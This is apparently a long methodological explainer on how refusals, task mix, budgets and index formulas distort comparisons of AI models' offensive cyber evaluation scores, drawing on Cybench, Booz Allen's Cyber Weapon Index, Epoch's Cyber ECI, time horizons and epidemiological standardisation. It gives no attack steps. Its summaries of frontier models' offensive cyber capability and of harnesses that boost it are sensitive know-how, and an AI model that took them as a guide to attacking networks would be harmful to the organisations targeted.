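| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 79% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 89 | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 9% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | 0% | none |

When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 9% to 100%, based on only 11 runs. DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused, falls from second place to fifth. Claude Fable 5 refused everything, so it has no score.

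Sol's 9% is weak evidence of its hacking skill. It scored 87.2% in a later set of runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date and the provider's systems may also have changed, so verification may not explain the whole difference. Their tables do not split the Cybench results by category, so readers cannot tell whether the models refused mainly hard challenges, or whether any of these changes in ranking is a case of Simpson's paradox.

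Newer models may refuse more than older ones. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59% in tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help. Refusal rates on ordinary benchmark tasks could be quite different. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability can avoid most of the problem by switching off its safeguards. CAISI did this for the closed US models it compared with Kimi K3, and AISI did it for Zero Energy, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains. Whether refusals should count as failures depends on whether the score is meant to describe the model's ability or the product available to the public.

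### Cost per solved task

The same effect can make a cheaper model look more expensive. Suppose an evaluator reports the average cost of the tasks that each model solved:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 10 solved at $1.00 each | 10 solved at $0.80 each |
| Hard tasks | 1 solved at $12.00 | 5 solved at $10.00 each |
| Total cost | $22.00 | $58.00 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.00 | $3.87 |

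New is cheaper than Old on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall cost per solved task is nearly twice as high because a third of the tasks it solved are hard, compared with one in eleven for Old. If New had solved only the ten easy tasks and one hard task that Old solved, its average would have been $1.64.

This problem can arise even when both models receive the same tasks, because the average covers only the tasks each model solved. When a model becomes able to solve hard, expensive tasks, those tasks then count toward its average.

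Kassianik and colleagues' data contain a real example involving a single model. DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $1.03 per solved challenge with a limit of $0.80 per run, and $1.45 with a limit of $2.10. Both figures come from the same runs. The higher limit let the model solve about four more challenges for an extra $18.45, or roughly $4.60 each, including the money spent on runs that still failed. By this measure the model became 40% more expensive, even though it solved more challenges.

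GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge in their study, $0.42, in the runs where it refused 106 times out of 117. Refusing costs almost nothing, and Sol solved the equivalent of fewer than four challenges in those runs.

The Zero Energy costs are easier to interpret because both models were solving the same cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and a difference in task mix cannot explain that gap.

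### Evidence from coding agents

When people choose which AI system to use for each job, nobody controls the task mix. Two 2026 studies show this with coding agents, which write software and submit it to open-source projects as "pull requests" that the project's maintainers decide whether to merge. The studies cover ordinary programming rather than hacking, but the comparison has the same structure, with agents in place of models and types of programming work in place of categories of cyber task.

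Both studies use AIDev, a dataset whose main part holds 33,596 pull requests from five agents to popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) kept almost all of them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept 7,156, requiring each to be closed, to belong to a project with a permissive licence, and to have a review or comment from someone other than its creator.

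The table shows what share of each agent's tasks in the larger sample were new features and bug fixes, and the agent's overall acceptance rate in both samples. The overall rates for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the counts and rates they give for each task type.

| Agent | New features | Bug fixes | Accepted (Rahman and colleagues) | Accepted (Pinna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
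| OpenAI Codex | 46% | 20% | 83% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 40% | 27% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 54% | 25% | 59% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 39% | 26% | 54% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 33% | 40% | 43% | 68.0% |

The mix of tasks differs between agents, and acceptance rates differ between types of work. Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 84.0% of routine maintenance, 82.1% of documentation, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. An agent that writes a lot of documentation therefore has an advantage in the overall acceptance rate. Task type is a confounder here, as stone size was in the hospital data.

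Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor, which seems too strong for some kinds of work. Acceptance rates differ by 29 points between the best and worst task types, but on bug fixes alone they differ by 37 points between Codex (83.0%) and Devin (45.6%). In the larger sample, the different mixes hardly affect some comparisons. Copilot's overall rate would change by less than half a point if it kept its own acceptance rate for each task type but had Codex's mix.

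Neither study reports a full reversal. In Rahman and colleagues' tables, Codex is ahead of both Copilot and Devin in all ten types of work, Cursor is ahead of Copilot in all ten, and Claude Code is ahead of Copilot in the nine types for which it has data. In all four pairs, the same agent also leads overall. No mix of work could have put Copilot ahead of Codex overall, because Codex's lowest rate (68%, for performance improvements) is above Copilot's highest (63%, for work on automated testing and release systems).

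Pinna and colleagues found that Devin did better than Codex on pull requests that add or change tests, with 64.7% accepted against 59.6%, although its overall acceptance rate was 16 points lower. But this result depends on which pull requests are counted. In the larger sample, the acceptance rates for tests are 50% for Devin and 84% for Codex. Requiring a review or comment removes far more of some agents' work than of others'. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex's pull requests received no comments, and Pinna and colleagues' filters kept only 9% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 44% of Copilot's. As with refusals, a rule about which cases to count can change the comparison more than the task mix does.

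An agent's mix of tasks can also change over time. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of new features in its work grew by 9.8 percentage points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that Devin may have improved more than this rise shows, because features are harder to get accepted. Whether the shift made acceptance harder depends on which tasks the features replaced. In the larger sample, maintainers accepted 71% of Devin's documentation, 54% of its features and 43% of its bug fixes. The shift would have lowered Devin's overall rate by about 1.7 points if features had replaced documentation, and raised it by about 1.1 points if they had replaced bug fixes. Either effect is much too small to account for the roughly 20-point rise.

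### Has a full reversal occurred in a cyber evaluation?

No full reversal in a published cyber evaluation seems to be on record. The clearest recent comparison by category points the other way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a test of finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
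|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On Easy, Medium and Hard tasks, Astra's lowest rate is 30% and Sol's highest is 17%, so no mix of those tasks could put Sol ahead. Adding many Elite tasks to Astra's mix but not Sol's could put Sol ahead, because neither model solved any Elite tasks. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to which tasks would lower a score, because Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones.

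The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that reversals do not happen. To find one, a reader needs each model's successes and attempts in every category, from an evaluation where the task mixes differed. Kassianik and colleagues' study has large differences in refusals and some differences in budgets, but it gives only one Cybench success rate per model in each set of runs. Because the challenges range from cryptography to web exploitation, data like these could contain a reversal between categories that no one could detect from the published tables.

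## Can published cyber indexes and time horizons reverse the order?

Some published scores can put a model that is better in every category below a weaker one. Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is a plain average, so it can do this only if the two models took its tests under different conditions. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI keeps the right order when both models have results on the same benchmarks, but can reverse it when one model is missing a result. Time horizons, which measure a model's skill by the length of the tasks it can handle, can reverse the order even when both models attempt the same tasks.

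### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 American and Chinese models by a score that the US defence and technology contractor calculates from two parts. The vulnerability research score measures how well a model finds flaws through binary analysis. One test program is small and has a deliberately planted flaw. The other is a large library of real software with a flaw that was new to the testers' field. The kill-chain score measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on a company-style network, from reconnaissance to full administrator control. Each model attacks the network both with and without login details. The index is the mean of the two parts:

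CWI = (vulnerability research score + kill-chain score) / 2

These are seven of the 18 results:

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 |

Each part has a weight of one half for every model, so the equal-weights proof rules out a reversal. The 18 models in the full table make 153 pairs. In 108 of them, one model leads on both parts, and that model always has the higher index. The choice of weights affects the order only when each model leads on one part, as with Muse Spark and Kimi K3, which tie at 38 despite very different strengths.

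Each part also combines two tests, using a formula that Booz Allen does not give. If the formula is the same for every model and rises with each test result, it cannot cause a reversal either. But the vulnerability research score is hard to reconstruct. Booz Allen reports that models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability research score of 0. If the score were a plain average of the two tests, a model that found the planted flaw would have scored about 50.

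Refusals are a bigger problem, because they can mean that two models did not take the same tests. In October 2026, Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models and put an asterisk beside those that refused to carry out cyberattacks without special authorisation from their provider. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused in cases where Booz Allen had no privileged account or the provider did not offer one, which suggests that some other models may have had special access. In its explanation of the index, Booz Allen does not say what kill-chain score a refusing model receives.

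The first ranking shows why this matters. Grok-4.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both parts. Suppose that Grok-4.5 had refused the attack test:

- With a kill-chain score of zero, its index would have been 21.5, and it would have dropped from second place to tenth. By the recorded scores this is not a reversal, since Grok-4.5 would no longer lead on both parts, but the index would say little about its ability to attack a network.
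- With the kill-chain score left out, its index would have been its vulnerability research score of 43, which is below Sol's 46. This would be a reversal, because Grok-4.5 would have led on the only part that both models completed.

Leaving out the kill-chain part would usually lower the combined score of the model that refused. The 18 models averaged 39 on the kill chain and 18 on vulnerability research, and none did better on vulnerability research.

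The treatment of refusals also affects comparisons between countries. In the October update, American models hold nine of the top ten places. China's GLM-5.3-Flash is seventh with a kill-chain score of 70, while the highest American score is 86. Anyone can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, without a provider to block an attack. If American models received zeros for refusals, the ranking would understate what they can do.

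An attack harness, a program that connects a model to tools and memory, can make an even larger difference. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when Sonnet had one. Without a harness, Claude Sonnet 5 had an index of 13, compared with 80 for Mythos. The published ranking avoids this problem because no model in it had a harness.

### How the Cyber ECI works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how the cyber version does this. Each benchmark has a curve that predicts a model's score from its capability:

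predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the curve's slope, which sets how sharply the predicted score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

Epoch AI first estimates the difficulties and slopes from many models' results, including results on 34 cyber benchmarks that are not in the general index. It then keeps the curves fixed and looks for the capability that best matches each model's cyber results. This is the value of C that minimises

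sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + λC²

The second term is a small penalty that helps the fitting process. Epoch AI sets λ to 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2), where M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. With 100 models and 50 benchmarks, λ would be about 0.0005. Finally, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

With fixed curves, a higher score on any benchmark cannot lower a model's capability. Suppose that the observed score on one benchmark rises from y to y + δ. If p is the predicted score, the squared error becomes

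(p − y − δ)² = (p − y)² − 2δp + (terms that do not depend on p)

The new term, −2δp, reduces the error more at higher values of C, because p increases with C. Therefore, no value of C below the old best fit can become the new best fit. In calculus terms, the cross-derivative of the squared error with respect to C and y is −2αp(1 − p), which is negative whenever the slope is positive.

If two models have results on the same benchmarks and one is better on all of them, it must have the higher Cyber ECI. A model that leads on only some of them may still score lower. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, and that a highly specialised model can have a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

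Both models' values must also come from the same version of the index. Epoch AI re-estimates the curves as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own results stay the same.

### How a missing benchmark can reverse the Cyber ECI

The proof fails if the models have results on different benchmarks. In this invented example, two benchmarks have identical curves, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. Capabilities are on the raw scale, and the calculation leaves out the tiny penalty.

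| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Fitted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | no result | 0.41 |
| New model | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Old model with both results | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

New beats Old on the benchmark they share but has a lower fitted capability. Because the curves are identical, each model has the same predicted score on both benchmarks, and the best-fitting prediction is the average of its observed scores. That average is 0.55 for New, which corresponds to a capability of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Old's only score is 0.60, which gives ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If Old had also been tested on the second benchmark and scored 0.30, its average would have been 0.45 and its capability −0.20, which is lower than New's.

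The reversal happens because the curves set the second benchmark's difficulty no higher than the first's, although it is harder for both models. If its difficulty were 1.25 instead of 0, the two curves would match all four scores almost exactly. New would have a capability of 0.85 and Old 0.41, whether or not Old took the second benchmark. The Cyber ECI can therefore handle missing results when its curves describe the models well. A reversal is most likely when a model is unusually weak on a benchmark that the other model never took.

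Adding a result raises a model's capability if the score is above the predicted one, and lowers it if the score is below. New's first result alone would give it a capability of 0.85 and a predicted score of 0.70 on the second benchmark. Its actual score of 0.40 cut its capability to 0.20. A score of zero can never raise capability, because predicted scores are always above zero. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular developed to test complete attacks. This probably lowered their capability only slightly if the benchmark's fitted difficulty is far above it, because their predicted scores would already have been close to zero.

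A developer could therefore raise a model's index by not publishing a disappointing result. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may release only their best scores, and it tries to limit this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. But several sets of results in the cyber index come from developers, including those on OpenAI's 15 internal cyber ranges. A model also needs results on only two benchmarks to get a domain-specific index, compared with four for the general index.

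Which results an index includes can affect how open-weight models, which anyone can download, compare with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short, self-contained cyber tasks, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. That put it four months behind on the short tasks and seven months behind on the ranges. An index with only one kind of result for GLM-5.2 could make its gap to the best closed models look smaller or larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the Cyber ECI to put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

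The best-documented omission from the Cyber ECI is Claude Mythos Preview's three completions of the Cooling Tower range. Leaving them out did not reverse the order of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Epoch AI still put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Adding the result would have raised Mythos Preview's estimated capability only if its average progress on the range was better than expected from the range's curve, so the estimate might have risen or fallen.

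A separate problem was that people had tested two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger. Epoch AI scored each version separately. If it had merged them, the weaker version's results could have lowered the stronger one's score.

### What a cyber time horizon measures

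A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. The length is the time that a human expert would need, since a model may take far less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the method for software tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

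chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An evaluator runs a model on tasks of many lengths and chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. The 80% horizon then follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

Researchers have published three main sets of horizons for offensive cyber tasks. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five benchmarks, ranging from single terminal commands to a contest challenge that took the fastest human team 25 hours. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that Peters helped to set up, later extended the work with help from ten security professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling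 every six months, safety researchers find* give its main results. The third set is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Study | Threshold | Example horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | about 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |
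| AISI | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024, as estimated in February 2026 |

These horizons are not directly comparable. For a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a better model's 80% horizon can easily be shorter than a weaker model's 50% horizon. The budgets also differ, since Lyptus allowed two million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) for its main results and AISI allowed 2.5 million. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Comparing that figure with Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours would make GPT-5.3 Codex look far ahead, although the two were almost level on the same budget.

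Missing results can also distort a horizon. Peters could not run two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, as agents on the capture-the-flag challenges, and counted them all as failures. This seems reasonable because the models were very unlikely to solve them. Leaving the challenges out would have meant fitting both models' curves only to terminal tasks that take an expert a few minutes at most.

### How a better model can have a shorter horizon

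A reversal can occur even when two models attempt the same tasks with the same budget, if each model has its own slope. In this invented example, both models attempt tasks of two lengths:

| | 15-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 70% | 0.49 | 23 hours | 1.3 hours |
| New model | 99% | 75% | 1.26 | 9.6 hours | 3.2 hours |

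New is better at both lengths, but its 50% horizon is less than half of Old's.

The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The fitted curve is a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of task length. Old's log-odds are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 on the short tasks and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 on the long ones. They fall by 1.35 while task length rises 16-fold, or by 2.77 in logarithms, so the slope is 1.35/2.77 = 0.49. A 50% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 0, so Old's log-odds have to fall by another 0.85. At Old's slope, this happens when tasks are about 5.7 times as long as the four-hour tasks, or 23 hours. New's log-odds fall from 4.60 to 1.10, so its slope is 1.26, and its success rate reaches 50% when tasks are 2.4 times as long as the four-hour tasks.

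New has the steeper slope because it is almost perfect on short tasks. Its fitted curve keeps falling steeply beyond four hours, although no task in the example is longer than that. The two models' curves cross at about 5.5 hours, where both have a predicted success rate of 67%. Old therefore has the longer horizon for any threshold below 67%, and New for any threshold above it.

With only two task lengths, a reversal can happen only outside the tested range, and both 50% horizons are well beyond the longest task. New's line is above Old's at 15 minutes and at four hours, so it must also be above Old's everywhere in between. If either model's horizon fell in that range, New's would be longer. The 80% horizons do fall in that range, and they rank the models correctly.

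The same problem can affect the 80% horizons of weak models. Suppose Old succeeds on 70% of 15-minute tasks and 10% of 4-hour tasks, while New succeeds on 72% and 40%. New's 80% horizon is about 6 minutes, shorter than Old's 9 or so, because New's better results on long tasks flatten its curve and both horizons are shorter than the shortest task. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon in this way.

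### A reversal in METR's data

METR produced a similar effect with real results on software tasks by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The altered results were at least as good on every task, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. If the altered results had also been slightly better on the longer tasks, the altered model would have been better at every length, but its 50% horizon would still have been lower.

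Unlike the invented example, METR's suite includes some tasks longer than both horizons, although none longer than 30 hours. A reversal can happen inside the tested range when there are many task lengths and the curve does not fit them all well.

METR traces the problem to unexpected failures on easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. One failure reduces the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by 6.9 if the predicted success rate was 99.9%, but by only 2.3 if it was 90%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty by predicting more failures on short tasks, but it also predicts more successes on very long ones, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. Removing the easy failures allowed a steeper curve, but in METR's test this substantially shortened the horizon only for Opus 4.6, which was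 closer to the limit of the task suite than any other model.

A poor fit can also make a horizon shorter than the raw results suggest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, even though it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and these failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

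Using the same slope for every model would prevent this kind of reversal. For each task, the log-likelihood contains the term

(observed success rate) × β × (log h − log t)

If all models share the same slope β, a higher success rate on any task makes larger values of the horizon h fit better, so a model that is better on every task must have the longer horizon. If each model has its own β, extra successes on short tasks also make a steeper slope fit better, which can shorten the horizon.

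If we fit one slope to both models in the first invented example, with equal numbers of attempts at each length, the slope is about 0.68. Old's 50% horizon is then about 11 hours and New's is about 26 hours, so New is ahead.

METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by testing how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions on both error measures. But it also makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so comparing the two no longer shows whether one model is unusually reliable on short tasks.

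### Do the published cyber horizons use separate slopes?

METR's standard method gives each model its own slope, and so does Peters's first cyber study. Lyptus probably does the same, since Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* describes the Lyptus study as an extension of METR's method. AISI's article does not give a formula, but it does say that AISI's tasks are too short to show how sharply the newest models' reliability falls on longer tasks, which is needed to estimate a slope.

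When a study publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, readers can work out the slope themselves. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives the relationship between the two, which can be rearranged as

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real results and about 1 for the altered ones. When two models' slopes differ greatly, their order may depend on the threshold.

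No published pair of cyber horizons seems to be a confirmed reversal. The most surprising ranking in Peters's study put the small model o4-mini slightly ahead of OpenAI's larger o3, but o4-mini had also solved a few more tasks. Peters thought chance was the most likely explanation, because each model attempted each task only once and few tasks took longer than ten minutes. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) planned three to five runs per task for the follow-up study. More runs would make each success rate more precise but would not prevent a reversal caused by different slopes.

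The risk is higher when models approach the limit of a task suite. Lyptus's 10.5-hour horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex may be an extrapolation, because *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, puts the longest task at 6.8 hours.

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the limit. With so few failures on long tasks, the fitted horizon depends heavily on a model's failures on shorter ones. AISI reports very wide upper error margins for both models, and says the models' success rates without the token limit are too high to calculate a horizon.

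This makes horizons a poor way to rank two strong models, but it matters less for measuring the pace of progress. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's researchers say the long-run trend was always more important than any one model's horizon. When AISI left single models out of its own trend one at a time, its estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

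## How can an unequal task mix be corrected?

The most reliable correction is to run both models on the same tasks. If that is no longer possible, an evaluator can recompute both overall rates for one stated task mix, average the comparisons made within each category, or fit a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty. In the invented example of Old and New, all of these methods put New ahead. None of them works properly when only one model has results in a category, and most can go wrong when tasks within a category differ in difficulty.

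Old solved 160 of 200 reconnaissance tasks, 50 of 100 web tasks and 5 of 50 binary analysis tasks. New solved 45 of 50, 60 of 100 and 40 of 200 in the same categories. New's solve rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher in every category but 20 points lower overall.

### Comparing the models on common tasks

*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) describes restricting a study to similar cases as perhaps the best way to prevent confounding by a known factor. In a cyber evaluation, this means keeping only the tasks that both models attempted.

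Suppose that New's 50 reconnaissance tasks were among Old's 200, that Old's 50 binary analysis tasks were among New's 200, and that both models had the same 100 web tasks. The two models then share 200 tasks. If each model's success rate in each category is the same on the shared tasks as on all its tasks, Old solves 40 + 50 + 5 = 95 of them (47.5%) and New solves 45 + 60 + 10 = 115 (57.5%), so New leads by 10 points, as it does in each category.

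The evaluator can also compare the models task by task. Tasks that both models solved, or that both failed, don't help to tell them apart. Suppose that both solved 83 tasks, neither solved 73, New alone solved 32 and Old alone solved 12. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, estimate the odds ratio from matched pairs like these by dividing one of the last two counts by the other, which gives 32/12, or 2.7. Their test of whether the difference could be chance uses the same two counts:

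χ² = (|32 − 12| − 1)² / (32 + 12) = 8.2

Two equally good models would produce a value this high about 0.4% of the time. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 95 and 115 as results on two separate sets of 200 tasks, the value would be 3.6, and equally good models would produce a value that high about 6% of the time. Pairing gives stronger evidence here because it removes the variation in difficulty between tasks.

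Most evaluators who test several models themselves already have paired data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for analysing AI evaluations, describes unpaired comparisons as uncommon. Unequal task mixes mostly arise when someone compares scores from different reports, or when an older model is no longer available to rerun.

Restricting the comparison to common tasks discards 150 of each model's 350 attempts in this example, and two reports may have no tasks in common. The common tasks may also be unrepresentative. If the evaluator drops every task that either model refused, the remaining set will favour a model that refuses tasks it would have failed. Greenland and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medical studies, where patients who drop out can undo the balance that matching created.

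### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation recomputes each model's overall rate as if both models had faced the same stated task mix. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the method to a dispute in London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick had compared districts by average age at death. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, and recalculated each district's average as if it had London's mix.

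The evaluator chooses a standard mix, multiplies each category's success rate by that category's share of the mix, and adds up the results. With Old's mix as the standard, this gives New the 71.4% calculated earlier. Other standard mixes give different rates:

| Standard mix | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Old's mix | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| New's mix | 31.4% | 41.4% |
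| Both models' attempts combined | 46.4% | 56.4% |

New leads by 10 points in every row, as the equal-weights proof shows it must. Keiding and Clayton report that Pearson and Tocher used the same rule in 1915 and saw the method's weakness, that different standards give different answers. If each model leads in some categories, the choice of standard can decide which model comes first.

Another way to calculate the last row of the table is to give each attempt its own weight. New made only 50 of the two models' 250 reconnaissance attempts, so each of those 50 counts five times. Its web attempts count twice, because it made half of all web attempts, and its binary analysis attempts count 1.25 times. New's weighted successes are 45 × 5 + 60 × 2 + 40 × 1.25 = 395 out of 700, or 56.4%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and it can be extended to cases where a model's chance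 of getting a task depends on more than the task's category.

Direct standardisation assumes that within each category, the two models' tasks were equally hard. New solved 90% of its 50 reconnaissance tasks, and the calculation assumes it would also have solved 90% of Old's 200.

The method can also give a lot of weight to a few attempts. With Old's mix as the standard, one more failure in reconnaissance would lower New's standardized rate by 1.1 points and its pooled rate by 0.3 points. If New had attempted no reconnaissance tasks, it would have no reconnaissance rate to put into the formula.

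### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation asks how many tasks New would have solved if it had been only as good as Old. The evaluator applies Old's success rates to New's tasks:

50 × 80% + 100 × 50% + 200 × 10% = 110

New solved 145 of these tasks, 32% more than the 110 expected from Old's rates, so the ratio of observed to expected successes is 1.32.

This calculation needs only New's total number of successes and the number of tasks it attempted in each category, so it can work with a report that gives an overall score but no success rates by category. Keiding and Clayton mention a 1905 study that used this advantage. English birth records did not give the mother's age, so the researchers used Swedish birth rates by age to estimate the expected number of births.

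For two models, the method is sound. The ratio of 1.32 is the same as New's directly standardised rate divided by Old's when New's mix is the standard (41.4% / 31.4%). The trouble starts with a third model. Suppose that an even better model, Newest, attempts the same mix of tasks as Old:

| | New model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 45 of 50 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Web exploitation | 60 of 100 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
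| Binary analysis | 40 of 200 (20%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |
| Successes | 145 | 268 |
| Expected at Old's rates | 110 | 215 |
| Ratio | 1.32 | 1.25 |

Newest is better than New in every category but has a lower ratio, so ranking the models by these ratios produces another reversal. New made most of its attempts in binary analysis, where it doubled Old's success rate. Newest made most of its attempts in reconnaissance, where Old already succeeded 80% of the time and even a perfect model would have a ratio of only 1.25.

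Each ratio uses a different task mix as its standard, so it compares that model with Old but not with the other models. For this reason, Yule in 1934 called indirect standardisation "hardly a method of standardisation at all". The ratios would be comparable if each model beat Old by the same proportion in every category, but New's success rates are 1.13, 1.2 or 2 times Old's, depending on the category.

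Hospital comparisons have the same problem. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) describes two imaginary hospitals with identical death rates, 3% for urgent patients and 4% for the rest. Nationally, the expected rates are 6% and 2%. If 20% of patients at the first hospital and 80% at the second are urgent, indirect standardisation gives them death ratios of 136 and 61, where 100 is the expected level. Direct standardisation gives both hospitals the same score.

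The effect was much smaller in real data from 61 Dutch hospitals. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated each hospital's ratio with the average share of urgent patients, no ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and the five highest and five lowest hospitals stayed the same. The Dutch health system still uses the indirect method because its adjustment covers so many patient characteristics that some combinations have few or no patients. A cyber evaluation with five or six categories can usually avoid this problem, so direct standardisation is better if the report gives results by category.

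### The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio

Another approach is to compare the models within each category and then average the comparisons. Mantel and Haenszel developed a version of this for studies of disease. In one example, they compared smoking among women with and without lung cancer, within groups of similar age and occupation.

For each category, the evaluator multiplies New's successes by Old's failures and divides by the total number of attempts in that category. The evaluator then does the same with New's failures and Old's successes. The odds ratio is the sum of the first results across all categories divided by the sum of the second results.

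| Category | New solved × Old failed / total | New failed × Old solved / total | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 45 × 40 / 250 = 7.2 | 5 × 160 / 250 = 3.2 | 2.25 |
| Web exploitation | 60 × 50 / 200 = 15.0 | 40 × 50 / 200 = 10.0 | 1.50 |
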